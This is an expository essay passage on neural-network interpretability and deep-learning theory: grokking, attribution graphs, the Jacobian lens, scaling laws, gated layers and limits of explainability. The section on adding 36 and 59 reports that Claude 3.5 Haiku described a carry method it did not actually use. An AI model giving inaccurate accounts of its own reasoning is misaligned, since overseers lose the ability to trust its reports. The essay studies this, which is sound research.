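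There are 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network was a small transformer, the type behind most language models, with one layer of attention followed by 512 hidden units. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Thousands of updates later, at about the 10,000th, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It looks mysterious from the outside because nobody had changed the data or the training method.

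Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and activations to find out what it had learned. They found that it places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The sum wraps around automatically because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which are the coordinates of the tip of the hand. If the two numbers have angles x and y, the network combines their coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

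cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives every possible answer a score. If a candidate answer has angle z, its score is

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z.

This is the cosine of the gap between the sum and the candidate, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the gap is zero. The last step needs only multiplication by fixed weights, since cos z and sin z are constant for each candidate.

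A clock with seven hours is small enough to work through by hand. To add 3 and 5, we place 3 at 3/7 of a turn, or 154.3°, and 5 at 5/7 of a turn, or 257.1°. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give

cos(x + y) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(x + y) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78,

which are the coordinates of 51.4°, or 1/7 of a turn. The answer is therefore 1, which is right, because 8 is one more than 7.

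The first column of scores in the table is cos(2π(8 − c)/7) for each candidate c. For the second column, the hand turns twice as fast, so each hour moves it by 2/7 of a turn.

| Candidate c | Score | Score at double frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
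| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. The faster hand gives those answers a low score and gives higher scores to 4 and 5, which scored badly at the first frequency. Adding the two scores raises the right answer's margin to 1.60.

Using several frequencies matters much more on the larger clock. With 113 hours and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with hands that turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the slowest possible one. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

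### How they checked

Many procedures add numbers correctly, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence of this one in the network's parts rather than in its correct answers. They could almost completely describe the weights that produce the final scores with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced each of those units with its formula, the loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy did not change.

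Better evidence came from ablation, which means removing part of a calculation to see how the results change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher. Removing everything except those five made the loss 70% lower, so the rest of the calculation had apparently been adding to the loss. When the researchers removed the ten directions instead, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

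This comes close to the compression that Lillicrap and Kording asked for. The network has more than 200,000 weights and produces over 1.4 million scores across all the pairs, and a formula with five adjustable numbers accounts for 95% of the variation in those scores. Whether 95% is enough depends on what the explanation is for, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. Someone who wonders how the network adds can ignore the other 5%, but a proof that it never makes a mistake would have to account for it.

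People knew from the start what function the network was supposed to compute, so the discovery was about the steps it uses to compute it. Those steps explain why the network gets right answers for pairs that weren't in its training data. They explain this better than a record of the arithmetic, which covers only one pair at a time.

The method depended on people recognising what they saw, which was easier for Nanda and colleagues because mathematicians already understood waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the network's algorithm "completely understandable" but notes that this use of waves is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact analysis would be difficult for other calculations on the same clock, because some have no known formula of this kind. The work of Nanda and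 colleagues also took a great deal of manual effort. Other researchers have since proposed rival accounts of similar networks.

### What happened before the jump

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the clock network to show that interpretability can also help explain how networks learn. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could return to earlier stages of training and measure how far the procedure had developed. They used two progress measures:

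- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. It falls as the wave procedure improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions when the five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on them.

They divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Updates | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
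| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The ordinary scores barely changed for 8,000 updates, while the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the wave procedure. The test results improved only when the network lost what remained of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the new one.

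The replacement happened because of weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. A weight stays large only if that lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Both solutions fit the training questions, but the one that uses waves does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. When Nanda and colleagues tested this by reducing weight decay, the jump came much later. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, it did not come at all. With enough training data, there was no delay between learning the training questions and passing the test.

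This explains why the waves replaced the memorised answers, but not why the network settled on frequencies 14 and 35 instead of, say, 15 and 36. The random starting weights presumably determined that, as they determined whether an exclusive-or network counted or compared. Nanda and colleagues also can't predict when a jump will come, because they have to know the final five frequencies before they can measure the network's progress towards them.

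### A wiring diagram for one answer

Nobody has an account this complete of a large language model. Because of superposition, even a perfect diagram of its neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by building a more readable stand-in for the model and tracing one answer at a time:

1. They train a new set of units to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, with a penalty that keeps most of the new units inactive at any moment. These units are the features. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them.
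2. They name features by looking at the texts that activate them. A feature that responds to Houston, Austin and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".
3. They run one prompt and add corrections wherever the stand-in differs from the model. They also hold attention fixed, so that information moves between words exactly as it did in the model. For that prompt, the stand-in now gives exactly the model's output.
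4. They draw arrows between features. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 2. The total input to a feature is the sum of its arrows.
5. They delete the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and keeps about 80% of what the full diagram explained.

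They call the result an attribution graph. It describes the stand-in, which may work differently from the model. Without the corrections, the stand-in is a rather poor copy. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. The corrections repair the output, but nobody can interpret them.

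Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in Claude itself. The way they make these changes guarantees that some of the effects on other features will match the graph, so those matches are not evidence that the graph is correct. They trust most the changes in the words Claude produces.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to represent possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

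When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also tried replacing the planned word with "green" at various points in the text, and this affected the ending only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. (One of the successes they list actually ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may have had as much to do with the animal as with the word.)

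These experiments explain why the line ended in "rabbit" instead of "habit", as well as some of the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features promoted "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. The experiments don't explain why training produced planning, though it was probably because a line that begins with the wrong words may leave no sensible rhyme. They also don't show that Claude always plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the stand-in lacked the right features or because the model was not planning.

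Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy applies here. Training rewarded the model for predicting the next token, but the procedure it produced can also predict tokens further ahead.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers differently from both Nanda's network and a schoolchild. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get one ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

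The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for its answer to the sum in that conversation showed the same two calculations as before and no carrying, which the researchers could not have learned by asking the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

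The feature for "6 plus 9" also appeared where there was no addition sign. One example was a list of scientific references where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore played a similar role in a context that looks nothing like a sum, as we would hope of a real part of a mechanism.

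### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the examples they published come from the successes. Even in these examples, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One limit is that the method holds attention fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, the researchers studied how the model finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. An important link between the features for "opposite" and for "large" appeared to work by changing where attention went, so the graph could not show it. Some experiments also required unnaturally strong changes, such as setting the "synonym" features to six times their usual level to make the model give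 a synonym instead of an opposite.

Nanda and colleagues can explain how their clock network adds any two of its numbers. With an attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues can explain only some of the steps behind one answer to one prompt. They suspect that the model takes similar steps elsewhere, but they can't guarantee it.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a newer method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They look for words that a model could output but hasn't, rather than trying to draw the full diagram.

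They call their tool the Jacobian lens. At each layer, it looks for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. The central calculation is

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. The expression ∂h_final/∂h is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each number in h on each number in h_final. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over a thousand texts. Any one text might use the idea of a spider in an unusual way, but the average keeps what the texts have in common.

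In their main experiment, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the middle layers. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. For example, 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would become 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". With everything else in the activations unchanged, the model answered 6.

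A similar swap on 50 such questions gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether swapping the animals had inserted the answer 6 directly. Spiders and the number 8 often appear together, so the "spider" direction might contain a bit of "8". They swapped the answers themselves, and this still worked in later layers, where swapping the animals no longer did. The model had apparently used the animal first and worked out the number of legs afterwards.

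They also tested whether the words found by the lens matter more than the rest of the activations. Without using the lens, they found the activation pattern for each unspoken idea, then split it into the part the lens could read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the readable part.

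Much of what a model does seems not to depend on these words. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The spider experiment passes Woodward's test, because changing only the animal changed the answer. But it identifies only a step on the way to 8, and doesn't show how the later layers get from "spider" to the number of legs. The lens also has no direction for an idea that takes more than one token to name, and Gurnee and colleagues sometimes couldn't make sense of the words it found.

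The title refers to a theory of the brain in which we are conscious of the few items at a time that become available to many mental processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, which added findings partly in response to their questions. The article *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on a model with public weights, so outsiders can check at least some of the method.

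### Ideas that people don't have

Texas, rabbits and spiders are familiar ideas, and mathematicians already knew about the waves in the clock network. A network could also use an idea that nobody has had. People might be able to learn it with effort, as they learn new ideas in physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that people could never understand, however well someone explained them. If a network relied on alien concepts for most of what it does, researchers with perfect tools could still fail to explain it.

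Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that this won't happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything that matters to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class, and the weak form is that they could understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, as well as notes, computers and well-chosen explanations.

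Interpretability depends on at least the weak form being true, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for it. They present it as a conjecture for others to prove or refute, and leave open which intelligences belong to the class and how to measure "most". The successes so far don't settle whether it is true, because researchers find it easiest to recognise ideas they already have. The model might be using alien concepts on the three-quarters of prompts that remain unexplained, or researchers might just need better tools.

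Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that something similar is true of understanding, and they suggest this result as a model for what a proof of Explanatory Optimism might look like. But the result is about carrying out steps, which a person can do without understanding the answer. A proof of Explanatory Optimism would also have to show that there is an account short enough for the person to take in.

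## The view that laws of training will explain networks

An engineer can predict whether water will run smoothly through a pipe or break into swirls using only the pipe's width and the water's speed, density and viscosity. Predicting the path of a single swirl is far harder. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory like the engineer's is emerging for neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. They want laws of training that cover many networks, rather than the procedure inside one finished network. These laws would predict overall quantities, such as how fast the loss falls or which patterns a network learns first.

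Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, not secrecy. Programmers can record every weight after every update, but nobody can keep track of how billions of weights affect one another. Simon and colleagues therefore plan to leave out most of the detail, pointing out that a map that showed everything would have to be as large as the world. They hope learning mechanics will become the physics of neural networks, with interpretability as the biology and the study of a model's abilities and goals as the psychology.

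A theory like this might explain why training so often produces networks that can answer questions that weren't in their training data, but it wouldn't explain why Qwen3 printed "Queens".

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible:

- Some simplified networks can be solved exactly, so a formula gives the whole course of training.
- Networks often become easier to describe if we imagine them infinitely wide or deep.
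- Some overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple laws.
- Researchers have worked out what several of the settings that engineers choose, such as the step size, do to training.
- Networks with different designs often learn similar things.

### Two weights and a sudden jump

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, studied networks that have several layers but no cut-off. The smallest such network multiplies its input by two weights, u and v. It has no practical use, because one weight could do the same job, but its training is easy to follow.

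Suppose that the input is always 1 and the right output is s. Call the network's output a, so that a = uv, and let the loss be (s − a)²/2. The slope of the loss is −v(s − a) for u and −u(s − a) for v. If the steps are very small, we can treat training as continuous, and gradient descent becomes

du/dt = v(s − a)

dv/dt = u(s − a),

where t is training time. Each weight moves at a speed equal to the other weight times the remaining error. The output therefore changes at the rate

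da/dt = u × dv/dt + v × du/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a).

If u and v start equal, they always move at the same speed and stay equal. Then u² and v² are both equal to a, and

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This equation has an exact solution. If the output starts at a₀, then

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

The table shows how much of the target the network has learned if it starts from a₀ = 0.001.

| Time | Share of target learned, s = 1 | Share of target learned, s = 4 |
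|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 43% |
| 2 | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 29% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 99% | nearly 100% |

For s = 1, almost nothing seems to happen until t = 2, and by t = 5 the network has learned nearly everything, though the rule is the same throughout. Both weights start tiny, and because each one's rate of change depends on the other, both change slowly at first. As they grow, each makes the other grow faster, until little error remains.

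The network reaches half its target when

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s),

which is 3.45 for s = 1 and 1.04 for s = 4. A network with a single weight w behaves quite differently. Its equation is dw/dt = s − w, so it moves fastest at the very beginning. Starting from near zero, it reaches half its target at about t = 0.69, whatever s is. Both the delay and the head start for the larger target come from multiplying two weights together.

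Smaller starting weights make the jump look more dramatic. If a₀ is 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the halfway point for s = 1 moves from 3.45 to 6.91, but the network still takes about 2.2 units of time to get from 10% to 90% of its target. Someone who tested it occasionally would see a longer period of failure followed by the same quick success. If both weights started at exactly zero, the network would never learn, because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other.

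Saxe and colleagues showed that a larger network without cut-offs can behave like a collection of these pairs. Each pair learns one pattern that links inputs to outputs, and its s measures how strong that pattern is in the training data. If a network had to learn both patterns in the table, its loss would drop from about 8.5 to 0.5 around t = 1, stay there for a while, and then drop to nearly zero around t = 3.5. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that suit the task, conditions that real training doesn't meet. However, Simon and colleagues cite several experiments in which ordinary networks, which have cut-offs, also learned simpler patterns before more complex ones.

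Nanda and colleagues could not predict when their clock network's jump would come. For the two-weight network, anyone can calculate the time of the jump before training starts, using only the target and the starting output. Other jumps may have other causes. The clock network's grokking depended on weight decay, which the two-weight network doesn't have. When a skill appears in a large model but not in a small one, we are comparing two separate training runs.

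### Laws for larger networks

Nobody can solve a useful network this way, but some large networks become simpler if we imagine them infinitely wide. If each of the 10,000 units in a layer changes the output by only 0.0001, together they can still change it by 1. Training can then succeed while each weight hardly moves, so the units keep responding to whatever they happened to respond to at the start. Researchers call this lazy training. If they scale down the network's output, the weights have to move further to compensate, and the units come to respond to features of the data, which researchers call rich training.

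Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating a 2019 experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. Before training, they chose a number by which to scale the output. When it was 0.1, the weights of the 200 units grew and gathered around the directions of the three units they were imitating. When it was 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Someone who searched for three features would presumably find them in the rich network and not in the lazy one.

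The step size also has effects that researchers can calculate. Suppose that the loss is cw²/2 for a single weight w, where c measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is cw, so with a step size of 0.1 each update multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.1c:

- If c = 15, the weight goes 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. It overshoots but settles down.
- If c = 20, it bounces between 1 and −1 forever.
- If c = 25, it goes 1, −1.5, 2.25 and so on, and the loss grows without limit.

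The limit is a curvature of 2 divided by the step size, which is 20 here. In 2021, researchers measured the sharpest curvature of the loss while they trained image classifiers, using all the data at every update. It rose gradually to the limit and then hovered there. When they chose a different step size, it levelled off at the new limit. Later work explained that the curvature stops there because, once the weights start to bounce, the bouncing pushes them towards flatter regions. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody has yet given a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

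Engineers use a law about network width. Suppose a unit's inputs are all around 1, and an update moves each of its weights by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the unit's total. With 100 inputs the total rises by 0.1, and with 10,000 it rises by 10, so a step that suits a narrow network can wreck a wide one. The "maximal update parameterization" corrects for this by scaling the weights and their steps to the width. Engineers can then find the best step size on a small model and use it on a large one. The theory strictly describes networks of unlimited width, and Simon and colleagues admit that it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths.

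The best-known laws of training are called "scaling laws". Within a family of similar models, the loss on new data falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. If the exponent for model size were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in size would multiply the loss by 0.79. Scaling laws hold over such a wide range that companies use them to estimate how good an expensive model will be before they train it. But researchers found these laws by measurement, like Kepler's laws before Newton explained them, and still don't know why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. The loss is also an average over many thousands of tokens, so researchers can't tell from it whether a model will be able to translate Welsh.

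A theory can cover many networks only if they have something in common. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with very different designs that turn the same random noise into almost the same picture. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a similar tendency in language models trained on the same text in the same order, but from different random starting weights. The models' predictions first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again, most clearly in the larger models. In the exclusive-or experiment, the random starting weights determined which of six types a network became, so it's encouraging that they seem to matter less in larger models. But similar predictions don't guarantee that networks reach them by similar steps, and Simon and colleagues note that whether two networks seem alike inside depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

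### Divine benevolence, or a curve that bends

Noam Shazeer's remark about divine benevolence is a good test of the view, because it concerns a design, the gated layer, that worked for no known reason. An ordinary hidden unit computes one weighted sum, but a unit in a gated layer computes two. It applies the cut-off or something similar to one sum and multiplies the result by the other. If that result is zero, it shuts off the other sum, like a gate.

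In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several kinds of gated layer in a language model that fills in missing text. Gated units need more weights, so he used a third fewer units to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 updates, the loss was 1.677 with ordinary ReLU layers and 1.645 with gated ReLU layers. This means the typical probability the model gave the right token rose from about 18.7% to 19.3%. The gain was small, but in shorter runs, which he repeated to measure chance variation, the gap was several times larger than that variation. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond his joke about divine benevolence, but gated layers have since become standard in large language models.

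*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) proposes a cause. With a single input x, a layer of ordinary ReLU units can only produce a line made of straight segments, which bends where a unit crosses its cut-off. A gated unit multiplies two expressions of the form "number times x plus number", and the product contains x². A gated layer can therefore produce pieces of parabola, which fit a smooth curve more closely than straight segments do.

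We can check the error for straight segments by hand. If a single segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) approximates the curve y = x², the largest gap is at x = 0.5, where the segment is at 0.5 and the curve is at 0.25. With two segments that meet on the curve at x = 0.5, the largest gap falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, a quarter of what it was. In general, doubling the number of straight segments divides the error by four, and doubling the number of suitable parabolic pieces divides it by eight. The error should therefore be proportional to P⁻² for ordinary layers and P⁻³ for gated ones, where P is the number of weights.

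Queiruga tested this on the curve y = 1/(1 + cos²(πx)), using networks with up to 50 hidden units and a training method that gets the error as low as possible. The measured exponents were −2.18 and −3.12, close to the predictions. He then designed a new unit that multiplies three sums instead of two. By the same reasoning, its exponent should have been about −4. The measured exponent was about −3.5, which is still better than the gated unit's.

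The results get weaker as the number of inputs rises. Queiruga expects each exponent to be divided by the number of inputs, so with two inputs the −2 should become −1.

| Problem | Inputs | Expected exponents (ordinary, gated) | Measured exponents (ordinary, gated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An artificial wavy surface | 2 | −1, −1.5 | −0.91, −1.55 |
| Measurements of aerofoils | 5 | −0.4, −0.6 | −0.25, −0.39 |
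| House prices in California | 8 | −0.25, −0.38 | −0.09, −0.09 |

For the house prices, gating made no difference to the exponent, and doubling the number of weights reduced the error by only about 6% with either kind of layer. The layers in Shazeer's model took 768 inputs. If we applied the same rule to them, doubling the number of weights would reduce the error by about 0.2% with ordinary layers and 0.3% with gated ones. These estimates may be too low, since the activations in a language model probably vary in far fewer than 768 independent ways, but they suggest that the test is far from the case that puzzled Shazeer. Queiruga makes the same point, and adds that what language models have to compute may not be smooth enough for parabolas to help.

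Queiruga's argument can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because one of Shazeer's own designs did almost as well as the gated ReLU without a cut-off. It simply multiplied two sums, and its loss was 1.648, compared with 1.645 for the gated ReLU. With one input, a layer of this kind produces a single parabola however many units it has, so adding units would not make the pieces smaller. Perhaps multiplication helps language models for some other reason, such as making it easier to combine two pieces of information.

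Researchers still can't explain the advantage of gated layers in language models, but they now have a proposed cause, numerical predictions that follow from it, and experiments that show where those predictions fail. They could next measure whether the advantage grows with size, as a difference in exponents would require.

### Is machine learning alchemy?

Shazeer's joke came about two years after a public quarrel over the same problem. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht a decade earlier. Synced (2017), a technology news site, quoted him as saying, "Machine learning has become alchemy." The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly. The post adds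 that alchemists also made many useful discoveries.

Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for about a century before Carnot explained them. He also objected to using only methods that come with a theory, which he compared to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

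LeCun's history is a good reason to keep using methods that nobody understands, but a weaker reason to expect a theory to follow, because we remember the steam engine partly for the theory it led to. The quarrel was more about priorities than facts, since LeCun agreed that understanding is worth having. Recht wanted the field to adopt physicists' habit of reducing a problem to a toy version they can understand completely. The network with two weights is one such toy.

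In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson (2018) distinguishes the alchemy problem, which is not knowing why a recipe works, from the "black box" problem, which is the difficulty of explaining how a particular system reached its conclusion. Gated layers are an example of the first problem, and "Queens" is an example of the second. Solving one may do little to solve the other. For example, even a perfect diagram of one model might not explain why gated layers train better.

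Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, returns to Rahimi's charge almost a decade later. He points out that doctors and neuroscientists also work with incomplete theories, and nobody calls them alchemists. He thinks deep learning differs from other sciences in two other ways. When something goes wrong in a mature science, researchers can usually tell which level to examine for the cause, such as the cell or the molecule. When a chatbot miscounts letters, it may be unclear whether to blame individual units, the way layers interact, the training method or the data. Networks also represent their inputs by features that people can't readily interpret, whereas the things other scientific theories describe, such as electrons, have well-defined properties.

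The second difference has shrunk since 2017, because researchers have found readable features for things like rabbits and Texas, though these account for only some of what a model does. The first is more persistent, and it makes the success of deep learning harder to explain. Nguyen's answer is that engineers didn't need to know where to look. They can score a system on a standard test, keep whatever raises the score and try again, and they can often improve it just by adding data and computation. Bridge builders can't work this way, because each failed attempt would be a collapsed bridge.

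Nguyen counts scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks as real predictions, because they hold well beyond the cases researchers first tested. But he thinks they are exceptions. Most of what people can predict about a network holds only for similar networks, whereas Newton's law of gravity covers both a falling apple and the Moon.

### A theory of networks or a theory of data?

Many researchers doubt that there will ever be a general theory of deep learning, because people have been looking for one for decades and the networks they can solve are still very primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks worth explaining are recent, that far more people now work on the problem, and that most sciences took decades to develop. They expect useful theories of particular parts, such as the laws for choosing step sizes, long before anyone has a theory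 of a whole language model. These are good reasons to keep trying, though they aren't evidence that a general theory exists. The laws researchers have already found are evidence, at least for a theory of modest scope.

A more specific objection is that a theory of training cannot explain a network's success without describing its data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels, so that a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". The networks memorised the labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. Networks of the same design trained with the true labels did well on new photographs. Because the difference came from the data, no law that mentions only the network and its update rule can explain why the second group succeeded.

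To make the mathematics manageable, theorists usually assume very simple data, such as random numbers, which leaves out the structure that a language model learns in training. Critics conclude that this is why elaborate theories have explained so little about frontier language models. The two-weight network has the same gap. The single number s represents everything the data contribute, and the formula takes s as given. For a language model, theorists would have to identify which patterns in trillions of words correspond to s, and how strong each one is.

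Simon and colleagues accept most of this. They say researchers need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it, and they include both in learning mechanics. They hope that a network's training depends on relatively few statistics of its data, and they note that different kinds of data have much in common. In many languages, for example, word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. But they list what a theory of natural data would look like as an open question, so for now their answer is a research plan.

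Some evidence suggests that a plan like this could succeed for the early part of training. Trott describes an experiment in which Tyler Chang and colleagues compared small language models with programs that predict the next word by counting. If "that" appears 1,000 times in a text and "iguana" follows it twice, such a program gives "iguana" a probability of 0.2% after "that". After about 1,000 updates, the language models were most like a program that ignores the context and favours common words. Later they were most like programs that use one previous word, then two, then three, then four. Other researchers have found the same order in models of different sizes, trained on different texts.

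Anyone can collect these counts from the data before training, and they roughly predict what a model will learn and in what order. As in the two-weight network, models first learn the patterns that most easily reduce the loss, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Later in training, the models learn things that counts of short sequences can't capture. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott also describes how models learn to tell the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb". In one very small model, certain parts of the attention step began to link "lamb" to the word before it at about the same time as the model began to separate the two meanings. Disabling those parts weakened this ability but didn't remove it entirely. The researchers had to examine the model's insides during training to find these parts, because counts of word sequences would not have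 shown them where to look.

Simon and colleagues propose a demanding test for any theory that claims to combine data and training. The theory should predict the exponents of scaling laws from measurements of the data, the network's design and the training method, before anyone trains the models. Queiruga did this for a single smooth curve. Simon and colleagues say no theory can yet do it reliably in realistic settings, but they expect researchers to solve the problem within the next decade.

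## The view that some behaviour will stay beyond human grasp

Simon and colleagues expect decades of work to produce theories of at least some parts of deep learning. Others think researchers will never understand some behaviour, however long they work. They argue that an accurate explanation would be too long to follow, that some calculations cannot be shortened, that a search for the mechanism would take too many steps, or that people lack the ideas needed to understand it.

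### Accurate or readable, but not both

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, asks for explanations that are completely accurate and that people can understand. He accepts that a program for noughts and crosses can be explained this way, but argues that some decisions made by a very advanced AI can't be.

His example is a bank's network that weighs 100 facts about each mortgage applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and their weights is just a copy of the network, while one that mentions only the two most important facts is readable but may be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network adds up points and approves the mortgage if the total is above zero. The applicant's income counts for 3 points and existing debts for −2, so the two largest items point to approval. If each of the other 98 facts counts for −0.02,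 they bring the total down from 1 to −0.96, and the bank refuses.

Yampolskiy argues that some of a neural network's decisions have no accurate explanation much shorter than the network itself. The argument uses a counting result from the theory of data compression. There are 1,048,576 different strings of 20 bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1). Suppose we want to replace some of them with descriptions at least 10 bits shorter. Only 2,047 strings have 10 bits or fewer, counting the empty one, and two strings can't share a description, because nobody could tell which of them it stood for. We can therefore shorten fewer than 1 in 500 of the strings by that much. The same limit holds for longer strings, and fewer than 1 in 500,000 can be shortened by at least 20 bits. Yampolskiy applies this result to neural networks because a computer can store a network and its input as one long string.

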